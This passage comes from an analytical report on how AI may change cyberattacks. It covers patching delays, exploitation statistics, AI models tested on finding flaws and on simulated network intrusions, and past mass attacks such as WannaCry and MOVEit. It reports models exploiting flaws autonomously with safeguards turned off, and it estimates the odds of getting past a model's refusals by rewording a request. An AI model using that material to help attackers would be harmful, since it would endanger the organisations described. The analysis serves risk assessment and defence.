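where n is the number of machines still open and under observation in each period and d is the number fixed in it. If the company fixes four of ten servers in the first week, loses track of one, and fixes one of the remaining five in the second week, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% still open. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* warns that throwing out the unfinished cases makes everything look faster than it is.

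Qualys has the largest set of records, with more than a billion from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record covers one flaw from CISA's list on one machine. For critical flaws in 2025, 85% of affected machines were unpatched on the day CISA listed the flaw, 63% a week later, 33% after three weeks and 12% after 90 days. In 2022, 56% were unpatched after a week.

The last machines can take more than a year to patch. For Follina, a Microsoft flaw that state-backed attackers were using before its disclosure in 2022, the average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, and Qualys found that around 15 of them still had the flaw a year later. For Spring4Shell, the median time to patch was 49 days and the mean was 266. Companies patch ordinary laptops and desktops fastest, usually within two weeks, because most have software that installs patches automatically.

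Verizon's yearly breach report also shows patching getting slower. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw on CISA's list rose to 43 days after detection, from 32 the year before, and the share of these flaws that organisations had completely fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the growing number of flaws companies face. It also found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, making this more common than using stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-found flaws.

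Companies can have a median time of six weeks and still completely fix only a quarter of the flaws if "completely" means on every machine. If each machine has a 90% chance of getting a patch and a company has 13 affected machines, the chance that it fixes all of them is only about 25%, and an attacker may need only one unpatched machine.

Other data sets give much longer times. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others, using data from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports that more than 500 firms took 159 days to fix half of all flaws, exploited or not. In the Qualys curve, by contrast, half the machines had a patch about two weeks after CISA listed the flaw.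 Qualys also supplied records for Verizon's report, so even the difference between two weeks and Verizon's 43 days is probably largely due to method.

Selection also affects these figures, since companies that pay Qualys to look for flaws presumably care more about patching than companies that don't look. Qualys also leaves out records that customers had marked as ignored, some of which may be flaws they had chosen not to fix. Its number of closed records grew from 73 million in 2022 to 473 million in 2025, partly because it covered more organisations. If the new customers patched more slowly than the existing ones, the share still open after a week would have risen even if no company had become slower. The rough picture is still that, even at organisations with above-average security, a large minority of machines stay unpatched for weeks after it is publicly known that attackers are using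 the flaw. Organisations that lag behind in security are almost certainly slower.

### From the first attack to the thousandth

Qualys compared how long attackers took to exploit 52 well-known flaws with how long organisations took to patch them. Attackers had used half of the flaws before disclosure, and for 88% the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to start exploiting the flaw. Qualys acknowledges that these flaws may have been more prominent than most. It calls the interval before the patch a breach window and concludes that only automated patching can close it.

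Time to exploit measures how long it takes for a flaw to be used against anyone at all. An organisation that patches a month after that first attack may still patch before an attacker reaches it. How many do so depends on how quickly attackers work through the vulnerable organisations, which neither time to exploit nor time to patch measures.

Herd-based security could disappear without any change in time to exploit or time to patch. Suppose attacks begin on the day a patch comes out and a company installs it six weeks later, close to Verizon's median. If attackers reach 1% of the remaining vulnerable organisations each week, the company has a 6% chance of being attacked before it patches. If they reach 50% each week, the chance is 98%. In both cases, time to exploit is zero and time to patch is 42 days.

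Conversely, time to exploit could fall from 30 days to one if a handful of skilled groups made as many attacks as before on the same few valuable targets, but a month earlier. Slow patchers would hardly notice. Moody's expects small and mid-sized companies to become worth attacking as AI reduces the cost of attacks, but this is a forecast, like Murphy and Stone's, and Moody's patching data from February 2026 can't be used to test it.

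### More flaws disclosed, and some more exploited

Disclosures have risen much faster than attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. In its main count, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (as reported in Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). One forecast for the whole year was 96,000 new CVEs (Greig, 2026, *Google*), but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

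These numbers don't measure danger very well. A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the new entries. The number of flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose even faster than the total, from 131 in January to 350 in August, but *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) notes that they were still only 3% of disclosures. Submissions to the American database had also been growing for years before AI could find many flaws. They rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

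Google had seen attackers exploit one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Its count of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. VulnCheck, whose list of exploited flaws is much longer, found little change. It counted about 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Change |
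|---|---|---|---|
| Google: exploited flaws per month | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January to August) | +70% |
| VulnCheck: exploited flaws per half-year | About 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 (first half) | +10% |
| VulnCheck: exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | About 200 (first half) | Little |
| Rapid7: serious flaws newly exploited per quarter | 36.5 on average (2025) | 43 (third quarter) | +18% |
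| VulnCheck: CVEs published per half-year | Second half of 2025 | First half | +45% |

Google's increase is the largest, and nothing published fully explains why. Its data run two months later than VulnCheck's and include an unusually high August. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 zero-days that month, against a monthly average of 11 for 2026 and 8 for 2025. Google's list is also smaller, so it may be weighted toward more serious attacks. The number of exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

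Most of the increase Google recorded came from n-days. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google's analysts say it is possible that attackers are using AI to compare software versions and read patches, because that is easier than finding new flaws. If so, the first effect of AI on attacks would be to shorten the time people have to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, and organisations that are slow to update would suffer most.

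### Attacks on flaws that AI found

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, including some from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity compares this with the firm's rate for all flaws, 1.4%, and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI-found flaws are nearly all recent, while the 1.4% divides all the flaws that joined the list in six months, many of them old, by the CVEs published in that time. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 CVEs appeared in the first half of 2026, and attackers used around 200 new flaws, or about 0.6%, within a month of publication. On that basis, attackers may have used AI-found flaws roughly twice as often as other new ones. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found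 flaws could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, and some of them had been public for longer than a month, so the difference may be small or absent.

The choice of software could explain any difference. Google found that half of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. It attributes this largely to researchers pointing their AI systems at important infrastructure. One such system, from the company Hacktron AI, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google treats such cases as an early sign and not yet a trend.

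All of these figures leave out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret. They also miss many flaws that defenders found with AI, because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE number.

### No wave yet, or slow detection

Christiaan Beek, who runs Rapid7's intelligence work, accepts the figures as they are. He told Pogorelec that the sharp rise in AI discovery is real but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as a working part of an attack, and in those cases people still chose the targets. Garrity similarly thinks the effect so far has been real but modest, and that the warnings in spring 2026 were exaggerated.

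This would not be surprising, because attackers had more known flaws than they could use even before AI. A hundred thousand more are of little help to a criminal who is held back by the difficulty of laundering money. The Golden Gate Institute's argument about bottlenecks predicts roughly this result.

The other explanation is that the attacks have happened but the lists don't include them yet. Garrity says that evidence often surfaces long after a flaw is published. VulnCheck has had a year or more to collect late evidence for 2024 and 2025 but very little time to do so for early 2026, so equal totals today could mean that the true number has grown. For this to hide a doubling, though, VulnCheck would have to learn of another 200 flaws that attackers used within a month of publication. Some late additions are likely, but 200 would be a lot.

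Secret zero-days could stay hidden for much longer. In Ablon and Bogart's data, exploits lasted almost seven years on average before their flaws became public, so a flaw that a spy agency found with AI in 2026 might not appear on any list until the 2030s. The 8% figure also depends on what investigators can see, and a victim's records may show what an intruder did but not whether a person or a model decided to do it.

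A bigger concern than delay is that every series here counts flaws, so a flaw that attackers used against three companies counts the same as one they used against 30,000. If AI let criminals use the same 200 flaws against a hundred times as many small organisations, VulnCheck's count would still be about 200. Of the 43 serious flaws that Rapid7 added in the third quarter, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by the victim, which makes them well suited to use against many organisations. The exploitation series also end by September 2026, so they leave out the incidents reported that autumn.

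## Tests of how well AI systems find and exploit flaws

Tests of AI systems can measure what lists of exploited flaws leave out, such as how often an attack works and how much it costs, because the testers choose the target and know what they spent. But the results hold only for the test conditions, which have mostly favored the attacker.

### Known flaws, new flaws and simulated networks

Some benchmarks test how many known flaws a model can exploit. Anyone can repeat the same tasks, so these benchmarks are good for comparing models. The security company MindFort describes one called ExploitBench, which consists of 20 serious flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, exploited all 20.

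A model may do well on such a benchmark because its training data described the flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's review of OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored only 39% when the company rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months. Memorisation probably explains some of the difference, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. The cause matters little to an organisation that is years behind on its updates, because an exploit recalled from training data works as well on an unpatched server as a new one.

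When a model finds new flaws in real software, it can't be recalling them from its training data, because nobody had found them before. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so testers can't tell what share the model missed. Testers can get a known total by planting flaws themselves, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers make by accident.

A cyber range is a simulated company network in which a model has to move from one machine to another until it reaches a goal. Ranges test the work after the first break-in, which used to need a person who could look around and adapt. They take a long time to build, so testers have only a few, and a model that succeeds on one network may not succeed on another.

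### Planted flaws in DARPA's competition

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition.

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AIxCC competition, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, according to DARPA. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the competition, gives the counts behind the final's percentages as 54 flaws found and 43 patched, out of 63. DARPA's page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams found, but 43 out of 54 would be 80%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* instead counts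 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% and 61%.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This is better evidence that they could be useful outside a competition, though it's impossible to say how many others they missed in the 54 million lines of code.

DARPA's figure of $152 per task is the cost of one success of any kind, including a patch, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw, so it understates the cost of finding each different flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final and found 72 different flaws between them, or about $5,000 per flaw. That does not include the full cost of a break-in, because teams had to prove that a flaw existed but did not have to build an exploit that a criminal could use.

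### Old flaws in well-tested programs

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

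The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system that Ozment and Schechter had studied. The flaw let a stranger crash machines over the network. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

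Mythos Preview searched FFmpeg, a program that nearly every large video service relies on, in several hundred runs that cost around $10,000 in total. Among other flaws, it found a 16-year-old one that both human reviewers and automated testing had missed. These results illustrate how a new tool can make it possible to find more flaws.

Neither of those famous flaws would help a thief much, because one crashes a machine and the testers thought the other would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model did write exploits for other flaws. One of these exploits gave a stranger full control of certain servers running FreeBSD, another free operating system. Anthropic also repeated an older experiment on patched flaws in one part of the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

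Single attempts on arbitrary programs usually fail. Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The model gained full control of the program in ten cases, or one in 700. Opus 4.6 had not done so in any. If each run cost $20, about as much as the OpenBSD runs, each success would cost $14,000.

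Searches at these prices could weaken the protection that users of obscure programs have had. A $10,000 search costs a tenth of a cent per user for a program with 10 million users, and $10 per user for one with a thousand. If even one in a hundred of those thousand users paid a ransom of a few thousand dollars, the ransoms would more than cover the search.

But FFmpeg and OpenBSD are unlike the software a small company is most likely to have written for itself. The testers concentrated on mistakes in handling memory, partly because a tool can confirm them automatically. A home-made booking website is more likely to lack a check on who is allowed to see what, and a model cannot confirm this by watching for a crash. Some evidence suggests that models have also improved at testing web applications. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, told CyberScoop that the step from OpenAI's GPT-5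 to GPT-5.5 was one of the clearest jumps of 2026 in this area.

Anthropic benefits if its model looks powerful, and outsiders could not check most of the results in April because the flaws were still unpatched. The testers published digital fingerprints of some unpublished reports so that readers could later confirm the reports had existed. They also hired security contractors, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

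Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This supports Murphy and Stone's prediction that many more people will be able to carry out attacks, at least if they can get such a model without its safeguards.

### A thousand ways to take over a Linux machine

Linux is the free operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, and its core is called the kernel. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search of the kernel with a new model made for security work. The run took place in mid-October. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures:

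| Stage | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 100% |
| Flaws the system could reproduce | 1,724 | 75% |
| Flaws with a working exploit that gives full control | 948 | 41% |

Producing the 948 Linux exploits took 30 hours and cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 each. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that a specialist needs three weeks per exploit. At that rate, one person would have needed about 55 years. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers many kinds of exploit, and the Linux ones may be easier or harder than average.

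Each of the 948 exploits lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take over the whole machine. In Lohn's terms, they remove one layer. The attacker must first get the account some other way, such as with a stolen password or through a flaw in a website, so the exploits are far less dangerous than 948 ways for a stranger to get in. They matter more on machines that many people share, and to intruders who have got into a company but lack the permissions to reach anything valuable.

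The cost of exploiting flaws with AI is falling quickly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that a similar run in July, with the older model GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 flaws for $513,690. The cost per exploit therefore fell from about $3,100 to about $1,300 in three months, a drop of almost 60%, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. OpenAI tested the exploits on a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on.

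The $1,280 includes the cost of writing patches, which an attacker would skip, but not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. An attacker needs only one good exploit, and the other 947 add little. Whether one would cost around $1,280 depends on how evenly the successes were spread through the run. If most came after a long and expensive survey of the kernel, the first would cost much more.

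Few people could have repeated the run that autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI initially offered only to selected security customers.

The run is relevant mainly to the shortage of specialists who can write exploits, and therefore to the capacity limit. It is less relevant to the cost per target, because the attacker still has to get into each organisation and find out what it has.

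### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the best-known cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and weak defences. AISI divides an attack on this range into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

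A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the newer version was better at The Last Ones. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

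AISI built harder ranges in response. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path deliberately planted for models to find. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

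| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below 78%.

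*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions, many of which helped the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

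The test may have been harder than a typical attack in some ways. Real companies have servers they've forgotten about and employees who open malicious emails, and Zero Energy had neither. Zorz also notes that a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved the results. For a trailing-edge organisation, the setup mistake seems the least important of the caveats, because its own network probably has many similar mistakes.

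*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reports more mixed results for the same models on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the "elite" group. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17% on the first three groups. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels can't be a very good guide to difficulty. But the results suggest that a model that always beats one carefully built network can still fail against most real targets.

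### What $168 would buy an attacker

A successful attack on the invented dental practice from earlier would bring an attacker $15,000, so at $168 per attempt, a success rate of about 1.1% is enough to cover the model's costs. The village sports club would bring only $600. It was not a profitable target at $50 per attempt when 5% of attacks succeeded, but at $168 it becomes one if more than 28% succeed. Better success rates can therefore make a small organisation a profitable target even when the price per attempt goes up.

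None of these tests included a criminal's other expenses, however. The models did not have to choose a victim, work out what it would pay, negotiate or launder the money. AISI's goal in Zero Energy was a particular administrator's credentials, which are worth nothing until someone uses them. If collecting a ransom takes $2,000 of a criminal's time, the dental practice is still profitable to attack, because he spends that time only after a successful break-in. The sports club is no longer profitable to attack.

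The $168 may also overstate the cost for an attacker with many similar targets. Each run on Zero Energy started from nothing, and the models did original research. Someone who attacks a second company with the same products could reuse what the first attack had found. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using another model's progress on the same system. This is a small piece of evidence that AI agents, unlike the attackers in Lohn's model, can share what they learn.

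### Defenders who respond

None of the published results from these tests involved a defender who noticed the attack and tried to stop it. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alarms. The models therefore had no reason to avoid detection. RAND argues that tests need to include active defenders because models will soon beat passive systems too easily for the results to mean much.

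How much a defender would have changed depends on speed. Suppose that an intruder is equally likely to be noticed in any hour, that it takes T hours on average, and that noticing the intruder is enough to end the attack. The chance that an attack lasting t hours succeeds unnoticed is then

e^(−t/T)

For the median times on Zero Energy, this gives the following.

| Average time to notice an intruder | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) |
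|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2% | Almost zero |
| 1 day | 53% | 17% |
| 76 days | 99% | 98% |

Equifax took 76 days to detect its 2017 breach, but a company with a good security team might well have stopped most of the attacks in these tests. The tests included no defenders, which seriously limits what they show about banks or ministries. This matters much less for organisations that have nobody watching their systems, which are the ones that have been protected by the scarcity of attackers.

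Faster models matter most to organisations that are neither very quick nor very slow to notice an intruder. A company that takes a day would have stopped most attacks by GPT-6 Astra but fewer than half of those by its successor two months later. These figures do not account for attackers slowing down to avoid attention or defenders using similar models to watch their networks.

### Thousands of networks at once

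Each test also used only one network. The twelve successes on Zero Energy were all against the same target, so they provide little evidence about how the success rate would vary between companies. A model that always succeeds against half of all networks and always fails against the other half would score 12 out of 12 on a range from the first half.

On paper, the capacity limit looks very weak. Ten thousand attacks at the median price would cost about $1.7 million, roughly 40% more than OpenAI spent on its Linux run, and they could all take place on the same day. If each took a human expert 20 hours, as AISI estimates for the much easier network, they would keep a hundred experts busy for a year. (The true bill would depend on the mean cost per run, which a few very long runs could push well above the median.)

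Real attacks on that scale would face problems that a test on one network cannot measure. A method that works on the first hundred companies may stop working once somebody recognises it. The attacker would have to manage thousands of stolen files and negotiations, and a company hosting the model might notice thousands of agents breaking into networks at once.

### How soon anyone could run such a model

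Most of the results above come from models available only through their developers, which can refuse requests or close accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten versions of a request with Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But an intrusion takes many requests, and repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice.

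These barriers don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares such models with the leading closed ones. The best open model in the study, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

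If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model with Mythos Preview's skills would have appeared between August and November 2026, and one that can do what GPT-6 Astra did would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are very rough. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the sudden jumps of April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had come nowhere near finishing The Last Ones. AISI also has fewer ranges than short tasks, so the evidence from ranges is weaker.

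The lag may be shorter for an attacker with good tools. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models alone understates the risk, because the software around a model also matters. The company sells cyber services to the US government, so it stands to gain from alarm about the risk. But AISI also says that it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

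Open models are also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. More attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, and until recently cheap models usually got lost on long tasks. Ziegler, of XBOW, told CyberScoop that this has changed in the past six months, and that cheaper models now sometimes overtake the leading ones when given more time.

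## Mass exploitation before AI agents

Mass exploitation means using one flaw, or a few, against many organisations in a short time. Attackers broke into thousands of organisations in the same week several times before AI agents existed, and tests on a single network can't show what happens in attacks of that size. Fairly simple programs did most of the breaking in, so these past attacks give a rough idea of what still protects an organisation once attackers can reach every vulnerable target.

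Small organisations should have suffered as much as anyone from mass exploitation if only the skill needed to break in had protected them. If the skill needed after a break-in had also protected them, many should have had intruders who did very little.

### Five attacks

SQL Slammer was a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, six months after Microsoft had released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At its peak, its copies were trying over 55 million internet addresses a second, enough to reach every IPv4 address in about 80 seconds if they tried none twice. The traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, although Slammer did nothing deliberately harmful to the computers it infected.

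The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017. That evening a researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped it from locking more computers. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

In January and February 2021, according to the US Justice Department, some hacking groups attacked Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs an organisation's email, using flaws that Microsoft had not yet announced. Microsoft announced the flaws and released patches on 2 March. Three days later the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported at least 30,000 victim organisations in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. These figures came from unnamed sources, and the Justice Department later mentioned only thousands of computers, so the worldwide total is uncertain.

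MOVEit is a program for sending large files, which often contain pension or medical records. The criminal group Clop began stealing data through it on 27 May 2023. A customer alerted the program's maker, Progress Software, the next day, and the company released a patch on 31 May, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

In 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited them before the late-July patches and three more afterwards. One of the groups, motivated by money, used the flaws to deploy ransomware.

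| Attack | Patch | Start of attack | Known victims | Speed | Estimated loss (2025 dollars) | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 machines | 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | $2 billion | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | Over 200,000 computers | Less than a day | $5.2 billion | Kill switch |
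| Exchange | 2 March 2021 | January 2021 | At least 30,000 US organisations | Thousands of servers an hour at the peak | – | Patching, then removal of leftover backdoors |
| MOVEit | 31 May 2023 | 27 May 2023 | Over 2,700 organisations | A few days | $1 billion | Patching, though extortion went on for months |
| SharePoint | Late July 2025 | Before the patch | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the sources named here give no figure. The losses come from *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), which collects published estimates for 24 events that each cost at least $800 million. Exchange and SharePoint are not among them, perhaps because they cost less or because nobody published an estimate.

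The loss from MOVEit shows how uncertain such figures are. Two other estimates, of $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion, come from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard cost of $165 each. By that method, one fairly small insurer, Wilton Re, would have lost $198 million, equal to nearly 80% of a year's life and health premiums. Johansmeyer found this implausible and asked several insurers and reinsurers, who all thought the total loss from MOVEit was under $1 billion.

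### Who escaped, and why

Once breaking in was automatic, attackers no longer had to choose their targets, so the victims included small organisations that would not have been high priorities. The Exchange attacks hit small hotels, an ice cream company and several senior citizen communities, according to a researcher quoted by the software company NinjaOne. WannaCry locked computers at 595 family doctors' practices in England.

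Small organisations may have been at greater risk than large ones from the Exchange flaws. ThreatDown's *Microsoft Exchange attacks cause panic as criminals go shell collecting* reports that a former head of CISA expected this because big companies tended to use other software. Duo explains that the flaws affected only servers that organisations ran themselves, not Microsoft's cloud email.

Uncommon software also gave less protection than it once had. Moore and colleagues point out that attackers used to ignore vulnerable programs that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines on the internet, because a worm searching at random would rarely find one of those machines. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Carlini and colleagues' prediction that AI will make obscure programs worth attacking therefore has a precedent. In 2003, it became easier to find machines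 with a known flaw, and AI also makes it easier to find the flaw itself.

The organisations that escaped had usually patched, used a different product or kept the vulnerable machine off the open internet, though some were just lucky. Before WannaCry, inspectors had assessed the security of 88 of England's 236 NHS trusts, most of which run hospitals, and all 88 had failed. WannaCry locked machines at only 34 trusts, so at least 54 of the trusts that had failed had no machines locked.

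Timing is part of the explanation. The National Audit Office says WannaCry probably reached two regions early on 12 May, before the kill switch was activated, and 29 of the 34 trusts were in those regions. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or outdated versions of Windows, but a well-managed firewall would still have kept WannaCry out.

In the Exchange attacks, the number of victims grew fastest after the patch. According to a timeline published by KrebsOnSecurity, attackers were compromising thousands more servers every hour on 3 March, the day after Microsoft's announcement. While the flaws were secret, using them on everyone would have risked exposing them. Once the patch was out, attackers had every reason to hurry. Many vulnerable organisations were therefore probably safe before March because attackers wanted to stay hidden, and they lost that protection when the patch was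 released. A company that took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reported, would have finished about six weeks after this surge.

Most of MOVEit's victims had no vulnerable server to patch. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 2,700 affected organisations by January 2024, and 84% of them had lost data through a supplier. A break-in at one organisation that handles student records exposed 1,009 American colleges and universities. Colorado State University didn't use MOVEit itself but lost data through six different suppliers. This resembles Kunreuther and Heal's model, in which a firm's own precautions do little if the firms connected to it have taken none.

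Quite possibly, most organisations that ran MOVEit escaped. More than 3,000 installations were visible on the internet before the flaw became public. Cybersecurity Dive found at least 100 direct victims, while Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) predicted that the number would pass 1,000. A CISA official said that many organisations had patched before Clop could exploit the flaw. But the patch wasn't available until the fifth day of the campaign, and nobody has published a good explanation of why Clop hadn't reached those organisations by then.

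Analysts also took months to identify most of the victims. In August 2023, more than two months after the thefts, they knew of about 600 affected organisations. By January they knew of more than four times as many, and hardly any of the increase came from new attacks. There is probably reason to doubt early victim counts in any mass attack.

### What happened after the break-ins

In the Exchange attacks, breaking into servers was far easier than making use of the access. Three weeks after the patches, Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (25 March 2021) reported that many compromised systems had not yet seen a second step, such as data theft or ransomware, and that the number of ransomware cases was still "extremely small". One ransomware group had left backdoors on around 1,500 systems but had not demanded a ransom at every one. Some of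 the follow-up attempts Microsoft saw were small or contained errors.

A shortage of skilled labour would explain this well. In the fastest cases, an intruder went from an early step inside the network to running ransomware in under half an hour. At half an hour each, one person would need 15,000 hours to do this to 30,000 organisations, or more than seven years of eight-hour working days. A team of 20 could do it in under five months, so the limit isn't very strict, but most organisations would presumably take longer than half an hour.

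But labour is only one possible reason. The first group was spying and had no use for ransomware. Another group arrived between 18 and 20 March, when few unpatched servers were left. By 25 March, more than 92% of known Exchange servers had a patch or a temporary fix. Some attackers spent time removing rivals from the systems they had broken into, and one closed the flaw to keep others out.

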